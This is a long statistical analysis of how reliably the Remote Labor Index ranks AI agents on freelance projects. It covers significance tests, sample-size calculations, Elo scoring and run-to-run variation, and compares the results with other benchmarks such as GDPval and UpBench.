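The last column gives the mid-p value because the exact test is too cautious with small numbers. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend this version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. In one of their examples, doctors tested 21 children for overreactive airways before and after a stem cell transplant. Seven children developed the condition and one stopped having it. The exact test gives 0.070 and the mid-p test 0.039, so only the mid-p result is significant at the 5% level.

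Neither version gives a value below 0.05 for Manus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A third version, which uses a bell-curve approximation, would give 0.046 if Manus had completed both projects that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed. This result is fragile because it applies a large-sample approximation to four projects and requires the most favorable of the three possibilities.

Whichever projects each agent completed, no two agents in the ranking could differ significantly on the exact test. A split of five projects to none gives p = 0.0625, so an agent needs at least six successes that the other lacks. Manus had only six in total, so it could pass the test only against an agent that completed none, and every agent in the ranking completed at least one. For two agents one project apart, such as Manus and Grok 4, the exact p-value is always 1, because the projects that only one of them completed are split as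 evenly as an odd number allows.

Comparing the first- and last-place agents also makes chance seem a less likely explanation for the gap than it is. Six agents form 15 pairs, and the largest of 15 gaps will often be sizable even when all the agents are equally good. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) argues that a ranking of several models needs both pairing and a correction for the number of comparisons. The simplest correction divides the significance threshold of 0.05 by 15, which lowers it to about 0.003. An agent would then need to complete at least ten projects that the other did not.

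A rough calculation shows how little the six scores vary. If every agent had the same true rate of 1.74%, the average of the six, the standard deviation of each score would be

√(240 × 0.0174 × 0.9826) ≈ 2.0 projects.

If six identical agents had independent scores, the highest and lowest would be about 2.5 standard deviations apart on average, which here is about five projects. The actual gap was four, so the scores are no more spread out than those of six identical agents might be. This doesn't show that the agents were equal, because chance would produce a smaller spread if many of the successes came from the same few easy projects.

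Neighboring ranks are hard to separate even in much larger tests. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) compares 13 models on 413 legal questions. The top two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, scored 42.9% and 40.0%. Opus 4.8 passed 52 questions that GPT-5.5 failed, and GPT-5.5 passed 39 that Opus 4.8 failed, a difference that is not statistically significant (p = 0.173). Only two of the 12 neighboring pairs differed significantly, so the results support a few tiers but not a strict order. By the same standard, the six agents in the October 2025 study belong in a single tier.

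A Bayesian calculation shows more directly which agent is likely to be better. Bowyer and colleagues recommend first assuming that every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely, then updating that assumption with the results. This gives about a 91% chance that Manus's true rate is higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but only about a 61% chance that it is higher than Grok 4's. Both figures ignore the pairing, and the first is probably somewhat too high because it compares the two agents that happened to finish furthest apart. Even so, Manus is probably better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, while its lead over Grok 4 seems to be very weak evidence that it is the better agent.

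### What could change on a second run

Some uncertainty would remain even if the researchers always used the same 240 projects. A language model usually picks each token partly at random, and an agent builds on its earlier choices, so two attempts at the earbud animations could turn out quite differently. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists other sources of variation, including tool errors, slow or overloaded services, and rules about when to retry or give up. An agent that relied on an outside video generator was exposed to most of these.

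Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. They ran three models in two scaffolds at two randomness settings, ten times each, for 60,000 attempts in all. With nothing changed between runs, the best and worst scores of a single setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

Setting the models' randomness to zero did not solve the problem, because small differences in how computers carry out the calculations can still change a token. In one example, two attempts at the same task were identical for 93 tokens, until the agent planned to "search" for a piece of code in one and to "check" it in the other. In the first attempt, the agent looked in one file and put its fix in the wrong place, while in the second it searched more widely and solved the task.

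Individual successes were less reliable than the overall scores suggest. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks in an average run, but only 15.5% in all five attempts and 52.9% in at least one. Some of the 25 successes in the Remote Labor Index would probably not have been repeated every time if the agents had tried again, and some of the failures might have become successes.

The point ranges from SWE-bench don't carry over directly, because scores near zero have less room to vary. A better guide is the ratio of the actual standard deviation between runs to the one expected if the agent had the same independent chance of success on every task, equal to its average success rate. This ratio was about 51% and 97% for two of the setups that Bjarnason and colleagues tested. If Manus fell in this range, its score on the same 240 projects would have a standard deviation of 1.2 to 2.3 projects. A second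 run could then easily have produced four or eight successes, and either would have changed its lead.

New projects would add further variation. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two sources:

total variance = variance from the choice of questions + variance from the model's answers.

Suppose the published rates were exactly right, so that Manus was the best agent, and the researchers repeated the study with 240 new projects. If the agents' results were independent, Manus would finish alone in first place only about 34% of the time. In the other repeats, at least one of the other five agents would tie with it or beat it.

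### How many projects a reliable ranking would need

The same reasoning can show how large a test would have to be. The target here is again an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, known as 80% power. If each agent attempts its own separate sample of projects, and their true rates are p₁ and p₂, the number needed for each agent is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

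The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For Manus at 2.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.83%, this gives

n ≈ 7.85 × (0.0244 + 0.0083) / 0.0167² ≈ 920 projects.

The gap is squared in the denominator of the fraction, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of projects required. Distinguishing Manus from Grok 4 would require about 20,200 projects per agent, 84 times as many as the Remote Labor Index contains.

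When both agents attempt the same projects, what matters is d, the share of projects that exactly one of them completes. With δ as the difference between their rates, the formula becomes

n = 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ².

More overlap means a smaller d and a smaller test. The table shows rounded values for the two extremes. "Full overlap" means Manus completes every project the other agent completes, and "no overlap" means they never complete the same project.

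| Manus compared with | Gap in the study | Separate projects | Same projects, full overlap | Same projects, no overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 or Sonnet 4.5 | 1 project | 20,200 | 1,900 | 20,700 |
| GPT-5 | 2 projects | 4,600 | 930 | 4,700 |
| ChatGPT agent | 3 projects | 1,800 | 620 | 1,900 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 projects | 920 | 460 | 930 |

Pairing could save a lot of work, but less than the full-overlap column suggests. Even a single agent doesn't complete exactly the same tasks twice, so two different agents won't. If Manus and Grok 4 shared three of their successes, telling them apart would take about 9,400 projects.

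Nobody is likely to build a test that large from real commissions. At $41 per work sample, 20,200 projects would cost about $830,000, and judging both agents' work at the evaluators' average pace would take about 15,000 hours.

*PolyRoute* (2026), a test of how well systems direct requests in 12 languages, calculates the smallest gap it can detect between two systems and concludes that its 322 items cannot rank systems with similar scores. At the 5% significance level, its formula for that gap is about 2.80 × √(d/n). For Manus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 240 projects, the formula gives 2.3 to 3.3 percentage points, depending on how much their successes overlapped, which is larger than the actual gap of 1.7 points.

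Running each project several times is a more realistic way to improve precision than adding thousands of new projects. In Miller's hypothetical test of 198 questions, the smallest detectable difference between two models falls from 13.2 points with one answer per question to 7.5 points with ten. Wang finds that when two models answer the same questions, randomness in their answers usually adds more uncertainty than the choice of questions does, so averaging several runs helps considerably. Averaging cannot remove the uncertainty about whether these 240 projects happen to suit one agent.

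### Why scores near zero hide differences

Miller suggests at least 1,000 questions for a new test, and the Remote Labor Index has only 240 projects. The ranking depends on even fewer. The six agents had 25 successes in total, so all six failed the same 215 projects or more. Those failures help show that the agents' success rates were low, but not which agent was better. That leaves at most 25 projects for ranking the agents, and fewer if some agents succeeded at the same ones.

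This is a floor effect, which occurs when a test is so hard that everyone scores near zero and real differences in ability produce only small gaps in score. Manus's odds of success were 6 to 234 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were 2 to 238, so Manus's odds were about three times as high. If Gemini 2.5 Pro completed half of an easier set of projects and Manus kept the same advantage in odds, Manus would complete about 75%. The gap would then be 25 percentage points instead of 1.7, and detecting it would take a little over 50 projects per agent instead of about 920.

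That ratio might not hold on an easier test, which could require different skills. The example still shows why a small gap in percentage points doesn't necessarily mean a small gap in ability.

Because each project is graded pass or fail, an agent that nearly finished 50 projects would get the same score as one that handed in 50 empty folders. Mazeika and colleagues describe all six agents as near the floor, and they added the head-to-head comparisons partly to measure progress on projects that no agent had completed. Leaving out most writing probably made the floor effect worse, since the 2025 agents might have succeeded at writing often enough to reveal differences between them.

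### What the six scores can establish

Failing to detect a difference doesn't show that the agents were equally good, because this test was unlikely to detect a difference even if one existed. If the true rates were 2.5% and 0.83%, and the two agents' successes were unrelated, the exact McNemar test would have found a significant difference only about one time in six.

Combining the Wilson intervals for two agents gives a range for the difference between their true completion rates. Manus's rate could be anywhere from 0.9 percentage points below Gemini 2.5 Pro's to 4.6 points above it, and from 2.6 points below Grok 4's to 3.5 points above it. Both ranges include zero, but they also include differences that would matter to a customer. If the difference were 4.6 points, Manus would complete about one more project in every 22 than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

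The evidence that all six agents had low success rates is much stronger than the evidence for their order. The highest upper limit of any agent's 95% interval is 5.4%, for Manus. Requiring all six intervals to hold at once with 95% confidence would raise that limit only to about 6.5%. Detecting a small gap between two rates takes thousands of projects, but 234 failures out of 240 are enough to rule out a high rate on work of this kind. The study could therefore show that none of these agents, set up as they were in 2025, could reliably replace a freelancer on such projects. Its baseline was also precise enough to make later jumps easy to recognize, such as the 15.8% that the Center for AI Safety reported for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026.

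## How the order changes under other measures

The agents completed too few projects for the automation rate to put them in a reliable order. Mazeika and colleagues also gave each agent an Elo score and added up the prices of the projects it had completed. Manus comes first and Gemini 2.5 Pro last on all three measures, but the order of the four agents between them varies. The Elo scores below omit decimals.

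| Agent | Projects completed | Elo score | Dollars earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 (1st) | 509 (1st) | $1,720 (1st) |
| Grok 4 | 5 (tied 2nd) | 468 (2nd) | $858 (4th) |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 5 (tied 2nd) | 441 (4th) | $1,280 (2nd) |
| GPT-5 | 4 (4th) | 436 (5th) | $1,180 (3rd) |
| ChatGPT agent | 3 (5th) | 454 (3rd) | $520 (5th) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 (6th) | 411 (6th) | $210 (6th) |

Manus ranked first on all three measures, but this is weaker evidence than three independent results would be, because the measures all use the same deliverables. Manus's dollars earned and automation rate also depend on the same six successes. A lucky run would have raised its results on every measure.

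### How the Elo scores work

Chess players have Elo ratings, which rise when they beat strong opponents. The Remote Labor Index scores use the same scale, but the researchers calculated them all at once from a set of comparisons:

1. They picked projects and pairs of agents at random and showed evaluators both agents' deliverables, in random order, next to the professional's. Every pair of agents met on at least 10 projects, and the median was 25.
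2. Evaluators answered two questions: which deliverable was closer to something a client would accept, and which had higher overall quality. For both questions they could also call the two equal.
3. If at least one of the agents had failed the project, the researchers used the answer about completion. If both had succeeded, they used the answer about quality.
4. Two evaluators judged each comparison, and a third voted if they disagreed. If the three gave three different answers, the comparison counted as a draw.
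5. For each pair of agents, the researchers averaged the results over all the projects they had compared, with a draw worth half a win. An agent with 12 wins, 6 losses and 7 draws in 25 projects would have a share of (12 + 3.5)/25 = 62%.
6. They added each agent's results against the human professionals and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to all the shares together.

A Bradley-Terry model gives every competitor a single score, R, and predicts the result of any pairing from the gap between two scores:

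P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

The fitting procedure finds the scores whose predictions best match all the observed shares. Two agents compared on only 10 projects can still get reasonably precise scores, because both were also compared with the other agents. Finally, the researchers shifted the scores so that the professionals' score was 1,000.

The 98 points between Manus and Gemini 2.5 Pro correspond to

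1 / (1 + 10^(−98/400)) ≈ 0.64.

Evaluators would be expected to prefer Manus's work to Gemini 2.5 Pro's about 64% of the time, counting draws as half. The expected rate for Manus is 56% against Grok 4, 58% against ChatGPT agent, and 60% against both Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

### What the comparisons add to pass or fail

Unlike the automation rate, Elo also compares agents on projects they failed. On the earbud animations, for example, an evaluator could still decide whether GPT-5's poor 3D model was closer to what the client wanted than Manus's clips, which had no model. The ranking draws on several hundred comparisons, with a median of 25 projects for each of the 15 pairs of agents.

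The researchers estimated the uncertainty in the scores with a method called the bootstrap. They drew a new set of projects at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and recalculated every score. They did this 100 times and used the spread of the results to draw a 95% interval around each agent's score.

A rough calculation shows how large a gap has to be before it means much. Suppose that seven entries, including GPT-5's second run, met on 25 projects per pair, were nearly equal and never drew. The 95% margin of error for the gap between two of them would be about

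1.96 × √(2 / (7 × 25 × w)) ≈ 73 points, where w = (ln 10 / 400)² / 4.

Here w is the amount of information in one comparison. Manus's 98-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro is larger than this margin, so Elo supports the conclusion that Manus did better work more strongly than the automation rate does. The evidence isn't conclusive, because correcting for the 15 possible pairs would widen the margin to about 109 points. Manus's 41-point lead over Grok 4 is well within the margin, as is every other gap between neighboring agents.

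ChatGPT agent gains the most from this measure, moving from fifth place to third. Its unsuccessful work may have been closer to acceptable than its total of three completed projects suggests. But it is only 13 points ahead of Sonnet 4.5, which means evaluators would prefer its work to Sonnet 4.5's about 52% of the time, so its place could easily be due to chance.

### How well evaluators agreed

Deciding which of two failed deliverables is closer to success is much harder than recognizing a failure, which is usually easy. Evaluators spent an average of 17.4 minutes on each comparison, six minutes longer than on a pass-or-fail verdict. With three possible answers, they agreed only 56.9% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues compare this with the 33% expected from random answers.

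That baseline assumes that evaluators chose all three answers equally often. If half of their answers were "equal", random choices would agree 37.5% of the time, and a larger share would raise the baseline further. Still, evaluators preferred opposite deliverables in only 5.9% of cases. In the remaining 37.2%, one evaluator preferred a deliverable and the other answered "equal".

Most of this disagreement probably did not favor any particular agent. Random errors pull every pair's results toward 50%, making the agents look more alike than they were.

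A more basic limitation is that a client would reject both deliverables in most of these comparisons. An agent can raise its Elo score by producing work that is better but still unacceptable, so the score is useful for tracking progress but little help to a client who needs finished work.

### Why Elo predicts too many successes

Elo scores also predict how often an agent should match a professional. Manus's score of 509 is 491 points below the human score, so its predicted success rate is

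1 / (1 + 10^(491/400)) ≈ 5.6%.

The prediction for Manus works out to about 13 projects, but it completed six. The prediction for Gemini 2.5 Pro is 3.3%, or about eight projects, and it completed two. The predictions for the other four agents are also well above their measured rates.

Some mismatch between predicted and measured rates is normal, because a single set of scores has to fit every comparison. But in a standard Bradley-Terry fit, the average predicted success rate against professionals equals the average measured rate. Here every prediction is above 3.2% and no measured rate is above 2.5%, so the averages can't be equal however the agents are weighted.

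Mazeika and colleagues don't explain the difference. The most likely cause is an adjustment that pulls extreme scores toward the middle, which statisticians often use when some competitors almost never win. It could also have narrowed the gaps between the agents. Whatever the cause, the measured automation rate better shows how often an agent succeeded, and Elo is useful mainly for comparing the agents with each other.

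### Whether newer models ranked higher

Among the six agents, newer models don't generally rank higher by Elo. Mazeika and colleagues write that newer frontier models generally do better than older ones in the Elo rankings, and Scale AI says on its leaderboard page that newer models "consistently" rank higher. The table lists the six agents from oldest to newest.

| Agent | Date | Elo score |
|---|---|---|
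| Manus | Most work from June 2025, probably with models from May or earlier | 509 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 June 2025 (preview version) | 411 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 468 |
| ChatGPT agent | 17 July 2025 | 454 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 436 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 441 |

The newer agent scored higher in only 5 of the 15 pairs of agents, and 4 of those 5 involve Gemini 2.5 Pro. Grok 4's model card, a document describing the model, is dated August. Using that date for Grok 4 would raise the count to 7, still less than half.

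It is reasonable to leave out Manus because it is a product whose age is hard to define. Among the other five agents, the newer one scored higher in 5 of 10 pairs, as expected by chance. OpenAI is the only company with two entries, and its older one, ChatGPT agent, scored 18 points higher than GPT-5.

The October 2025 scores don't show whether progress had continued or stopped. The five dated models came out within about four months of each other, and differences between companies and scaffolds could easily hide four months of progress. Measuring progress would require a comparison over a longer period.

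### Dollars earned

An agent's dollars earned is the total that human professionals charged for the projects it completed. If a professional had charged $200 for a logo job that Manus completed, Manus would earn $200, regardless of what its own work cost to produce. An agent that completed every project would earn $143,991.

This measure favors agents that completed expensive projects. Grok 4 and Sonnet 4.5 each completed five, but Sonnet 4.5's projects averaged $256 and Grok 4's averaged $172. GPT-5 had the highest average, $295, so it ranked above Grok 4 despite completing one fewer project. All six agents' averages are far below the $632.60 average for all projects in the set.

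One expensive project can change how the agents rank by earnings. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had completed one more project of average price, its total would have risen from $210 to about $843, ahead of ChatGPT agent and almost level with Grok 4. If it had instead completed the most expensive project, priced at $22,500, it would have earned about 13 times as much as Manus.

Manus also holds first place only narrowly, having earned $440 more than Sonnet 4.5. Prices roughly follow a log-normal distribution, with a few very large values raising the average ($632.60) far above the median ($200). Under that distribution, about 30% of projects would cost more than $440, and one more success on any of them would have put Sonnet 4.5 first.

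Missing prices add to the uncertainty. About 12 of the 240 projects have no recorded price, and the researchers dropped them from calculations that needed one. Completing one of these projects would raise an agent's automation rate but add nothing to its earnings. It would not be surprising if one or two of the agents' 25 successes were on these projects.

Grok 4's fourth place on this measure deserves some caution. It earned $858 from five projects, the same amount GPT-5 earned from two in its unranked run on the virtual desktop, while every other total in the study is a multiple of $10. Both agents may have completed the same oddly priced project, with their other projects adding up to the same amount by coincidence, or the researchers may have copied a figure into the wrong row.

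Dollars earned and the automation rate might give similar results in the long run, because the newer models that the Center for AI Safety tested did no worse on longer projects, which usually cost more. But each agent had only two to six successes, so dollars earned depends too much on the prices of individual projects to be a better measure than a simple count.

### Autoflation

The study's fourth measure, autoflation, is its estimate of how much clients could save on the whole set of projects:

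autoflation = 1 − (total cost using the cheapest successful method) / (total cost using people).

Suppose a professional charged $200 for a logo and two agents also succeeded, one for $2 and the other for $3. Autoflation includes only the cheaper success, a saving of $198. Because it pools the agents' successes, it cannot be used to rank them.

Scale AI describes a related measure for a single agent, cost savings, which is the average percentage saved per project, counting failures as 0%. An AI deliverable cost $2.34 on average, so a success on a $200 project would save almost 99%. Ranking the agents by cost savings would therefore give nearly the same order as ranking them by automation rate.

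Both measures leave out the cost of failed attempts and of checking the work. Manus earned an average of $7.17 per attempted project. Subtracting the average generation cost of $2.34 leaves $4.83 to pay someone to check each deliverable. At the study's checking time of 11.4 minutes, a client would save money only if the checker earned less than about $25 an hour.

### How the same models did on office work

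OpenAI's GDPval is a useful comparison because it tested three of the same models at almost the same time. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported the results on 25 September, and the paper followed in October. GDPval's main experiment covered 220 tasks from 44 occupations.

Claude Opus 4.1, a larger Anthropic model than Sonnet 4.5, came first. Patwardhan and colleagues report that it equaled or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons, while GPT-5 did so in about 39%. Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro finished behind GPT-5 but well ahead of the older GPT-4o, which scored 12.4%, according to TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks*. The test did not include Manus or ChatGPT agent.

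GPT-5 beat Grok 4 on GDPval but finished behind it on the Remote Labor Index in both completed projects and Elo. Both results could be right, because the benchmarks test different kinds of work. Brand and Burnham describe GDPval as mostly research and writing, delivered as text or Microsoft Office files, while the Remote Labor Index consists mainly of multimedia work. Mazeika and colleagues counted 72 file types in their projects and 24 in GDPval.

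The order within GDPval depended on the type of work. Claude Opus 4.1 led overall, but GPT-5 did better on plain-text tasks, winning 22% of them to Claude's 14%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025). Claude won 45% of the Excel tasks and 48% of the PowerPoint tasks. A version of GDPval with more plain-text tasks could have put GPT-5 first.

The models also failed for different reasons. Patwardhan and colleagues found that GPT-5 was the best at following instructions and lost mainly because of bad formatting, while Claude's work looked better. Gemini and Grok often failed to deliver promised files, didn't use the data they were given, or used the wrong format.

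The setup could have caused some of those failures. The researchers ran Claude through its own website so it could use a new feature for creating files, and they gave OpenAI's models web search and a tool for running code. Brand and Burnham point out that the researchers gave no such details for Gemini or Grok. A model without good tools for creating files would fail to deliver some of them. On the Remote Labor Index, by contrast, Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all had the same tools.

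Another GDPval experiment shows how much instructions can affect results. The researchers told GPT-5 to convert its files to images and inspect them before submitting its work. The share of runs in which it inspected its work rose from 15% to 97%, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points, more than half the gap between GPT-5 and Opus 4.1. Sonnet 4.5 may have gained a similar advantage from its instructions on the Remote Labor Index.

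GDPval's main advantage is that its scores are far above zero. Opus 4.1's result is equivalent to success on about 105 of the 220 tasks and GPT-5's to about 86, a gap of 19. If each model had attempted a separate set of 220 tasks once, that gap would be just short of statistically significant. The actual comparison was more precise because both models attempted the same tasks, three times each, and three experts graded every attempt.

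The two tests also set different standards. When other experts reviewed the GPT-5 work that had lost to a professional's on GDPval, they most often rated it "acceptable but subpar", so a model can lose a comparison there with work that someone could still use. Many rejected deliverables on the Remote Labor Index had much more serious faults, such as empty files.

### Upwork's own test

Upwork, the marketplace that supplied most of the Remote Labor Index projects, has its own test of AI agents. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 322 jobs that clients had posted and paid for. These jobs were much easier than the Remote Labor Index projects. Upwork chose simple, clearly defined jobs on which agents had a reasonable chance, and 90% of them cost between $10 and $200. Upwork estimates that such jobs make up less than 6% of its business by value.

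For each job, an experienced freelancer wrote a rubric of 5 to 20 requirements. One job was to compile a spreadsheet of US banks from a website. Its rubric required every bank on the site, separate columns for details such as address and phone number, and data that matched the source. An agent completed a job only if its work met every requirement marked "critical" or "important".

All three models used the same simple scaffold, which let them read attachments and save files but not search the web. Yi and colleagues report these results, from which the job counts are calculated:

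| Model | Completed on first attempt | Jobs, of 322 | Completed after one round of human feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 128 | 51.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 64 | 32.3% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 63 | 33.5% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro completed one more job than GPT-5, but after a round of feedback GPT-5 led by about four. Their order also depended on the type of work. GPT-5 completed 14% of the writing jobs and Gemini 2.5 Pro 4%, but in sales and marketing Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 17% and GPT-5 7%. But Sonnet 4 completed twice as many jobs as either of them, so chance can't plausibly explain its lead.

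Although Claude Sonnet 4 is older than GPT-5, it did far better on Upwork's jobs in an identical scaffold, which may also help explain Manus's first place on the Remote Labor Index. Manus probably ran on Sonnet 4 or the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the age of those models was the best reason to think its software had helped. But if Manus was using Sonnet 4 in June, its underlying model may already have been quite strong at freelance work, and its software may have contributed less than the release dates suggest.

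The comparison is not clear-cut, because UpBench has no video, audio or 3D animation tasks and includes a lot of writing, which the Remote Labor Index left out. GPT-5 might also have done better with web search and a more capable scaffold.

The most consistent result across these tests is that a Claude model finished ahead of GPT-5. Sonnet 4.5 led GPT-5 by one project, 5 Elo points and $100 on the Remote Labor Index, each of which would mean almost nothing alone. Opus 4.1 led it by nearly 9 percentage points on GDPval, and Sonnet 4 by 20 on UpBench. These are three different Claude models, so the results don't show that Sonnet 4.5 in particular was better than GPT-5, but they make its small lead more believable. Grok 4's lead over GPT-5 has no such support, because GPT-5 ranked above Grok 4 on GDPval and UpBench did not include Grok 4.

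## What later runs on the same projects show

Anthropic's models stayed ahead of OpenAI's when the researchers tested newer versions on the same 240 projects. Scale AI lists ten later entries up to July 2026. *The Looming Labor Cliff*, by the technology analyst Hinchcliffe (2026), attributes three more scores, from November, to Anthropic's published comparisons. The project counts below are calculated from the rates, and the last column compares each entry with the same maker's best result in October 2025.

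| Maker | Later entry | Published rate | Projects completed, of 240 | Change since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butterfly Effect | Manus 1.5 | 2.50% | 6 | 0 |
| Butterfly Effect | Manus 1.6 Max | 2.92% | 7 | +1 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 1.25% | 3 | +1 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2, default setting | 2.08% | 5 | +1 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2, medium setting | 2.50% | 6 | +2 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 | +11 |
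| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 | +46 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 | +4 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 | +5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 | +15 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | +33 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 | +46 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 | +94 |

xAI has no later entry, and the Center for AI Safety still used Grok 4 to represent the company in its July 2026 chart. There also seem to be no published scores for Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

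### What each maker's scores add to the October order

The score of a company's newer model is only indirect evidence about the older one. This evidence is most useful for Manus, whose score hardly changed. Manus 1.5 completed six projects, as many as Manus 1.0, and Manus 1.6 Max completed seven. If the three versions were about equally good, their results can be pooled into 19 successes in 720 attempts, or 2.6%, so the six successes in October were probably not a fluke. But the newer versions may have been better, as Butterfly Effect presumably intended, and in that case the similar scores would be a mild sign that Manus 1.0 had been lucky.

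Google's results changed just as little. Gemini 3 Pro completed three projects, one more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had come last. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* notes that this put the newer model behind much older systems, including four of the six agents from October. Together, Google's two models succeeded in 5 of 480 attempts, or 1.0%. An exact test comparing this with Manus's 19 in 720 gives a p-value of about 0.06. The test is rough because it treats repeated attempts at the same projects as independent and ignores changes of version and setup. Still, the evidence for a gap between first and last place looks somewhat stronger with these runs than it did in October.

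GPT-5.2's results illustrate how little a single project means. Scale AI lists the model twice, with five successes at its default setting and six at medium, which presumably refers to how much the model reasons before it acts. In the October table, five successes would have tied for second place and six for first. The Center for AI Safety's chart shows only the higher result, so GPT-5.2 benefits from the better of two runs, as GPT-5 did.

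Anthropic's models improved more steadily, from five projects with Sonnet 4.5 to nine with Opus 4.5 and ten with Opus 4.6. Neither gain would be significant on the exact test for paired results, which requires a lead of at least six projects. Opus 4.6 ran in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's own agent product, so more than the model had changed.

Anthropic's best entry beat OpenAI's best in October, in the runs that followed, in July and in November. This is only weak evidence that Sonnet 4.5's one-project lead over GPT-5 reflected a real difference, because Anthropic had more entries in the later rounds and so more chances at a high score. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was only one project behind Opus 5.5, and Anthropic's large lead came entirely from Fable 5.2.

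### How the record rose

The scores barely moved for months after October. On 17 June 2026 the best was still Opus 4.6's 4.17%, according to 商傳媒's *AI Agent表現不如預期 新研究揭不到5%任務能獨力完成* (2026), a Taiwanese news article. In the article, Udari Madhushani Sehwag, a head of research at Scale AI, said she did not expect agents' abilities to improve quickly. She saw reliability as the bottleneck, because agents could do parts of a job but had trouble understanding the brief, completing every component and combining them into a coherent whole.

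Less than three weeks later, the record had almost quadrupled. On 6 July, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported in his newsletter that Fable 5 had scored about 16%. Anthropic had already released the model by 17 June, when it was temporarily offline, but nobody had yet published a score for it. Human evaluation takes time, so the leaderboard can trail the best models by weeks or months.

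Hinchcliffe describes the record as having doubled roughly every three months, and the arithmetic supports him:

log₂(41.25 / 2.5) ≈ 4.0 doublings in a little over 12 months.

But the doublings were very unevenly spaced. The record less than doubled in the seven and a half months to mid-June, then doubled more than three times in the next five months. The pace can't last much longer, as Hinchcliffe also warns, because a score of 41.3% can double only once more before it reaches 100%.

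Training on the test projects can't explain much of the rise. Scale AI lists such training as a risk for the ten projects that the researchers released publicly, but even if Fable 5.2 had memorized all ten, it would still have completed 89 others.

### The 2026 setup

The July results came from a very different setup than the researchers had used for the plain models in October. The Center for AI Safety says it now runs each model in the strongest scaffold available for its family, with few changes, so that the test resembles how people use the models. In one of the projects, a client wants a 3D model of an existing engagement ring with its emerald-cut stone replaced by a marquise cut, a long shape with pointed ends. The client also wants photorealistic pictures of the ring in rose gold and yellow gold, and supplies a reference photo and a table of specifications.

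1. The researchers place the model in its maker's own coding agent, which is Claude Code for Anthropic's models and Codex CLI for OpenAI's. Software developers use both every day. The researchers add a tool for operating a screen, so the model can take a screenshot, click or type, and take another screenshot to see what happened.
2. The agent works on a complete Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications already installed. For the ring it could use Blender, FreeCAD or OpenSCAD. Other projects might call for Inkscape for vector graphics, Kdenlive for video, or MuseScore for sheet music.
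3. It has up to 24 hours for the project, compared with a default of one hour in the 2025 desktop scaffold. If the job involves heavy rendering, video encoding or simulation, it also gets an A100, a powerful graphics processor made by Nvidia. The model runs at a high reasoning setting.
4. When the agent, which the researchers call the worker, has finished, a second agent, the critic, reviews the result as a demanding client would.
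5. The worker revises the ring and the critic reviews it again. The loop ends when the critic is satisfied or the money runs out. The limit is $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5.

In 2025, agents usually stopped long before they reached the $30 limit. When the critic finds a problem, such as a missing prong on a ring, the worker goes back to fix it. The Center for AI Safety reports that this loop lets agents use additional budget to produce better deliverables.

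The critic probably misses many flaws. It has to open professional software and notice what a client would notice. The Center's automated judge did this badly and approved far too much of the newer models' work. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier models, but its prongs were crude and rounded, and evaluators would not have accepted it. Either the critic accepted the prongs or the worker ran out of money before it could fix them.

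Better work doesn't always raise the automation rate. The Center for AI Safety also showed the tree-care advertisement, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had failed in 2025, and the apartment project with the redesigned bathroom. The newer models' animation for the advertisement was smoother and followed the voice-over more closely. Their floor plans for the apartment were more accurate, and their 3D models were more detailed. Fable 5 still fell short of a professional standard on both projects, so these improvements add nothing to the automation rate.

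### Dividing the rise between model and setup

Since the researchers changed the models and the setup together, the published scores can't show how much each contributed. Take the rise from Sonnet 4.5's five projects to Opus 4.8's 20. If S(model, setup) is the number of projects completed, the increase of 15 has two parts:

effect of setup = S(Sonnet 4.5, 2026) − S(Sonnet 4.5, 2025)

effect of model = S(Opus 4.8, 2026) − S(Sonnet 4.5, 2026)

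No one has published a run of Sonnet 4.5 in the 2026 setup, so it is unclear how many of the 15 additional successes came from the setup and how many from the model. If Sonnet 4.5 had completed 8 projects in that setup, the setup would account for 3 of the additional successes and the model for 12. If it had completed 15, the setup would account for 10 and the model for 5.

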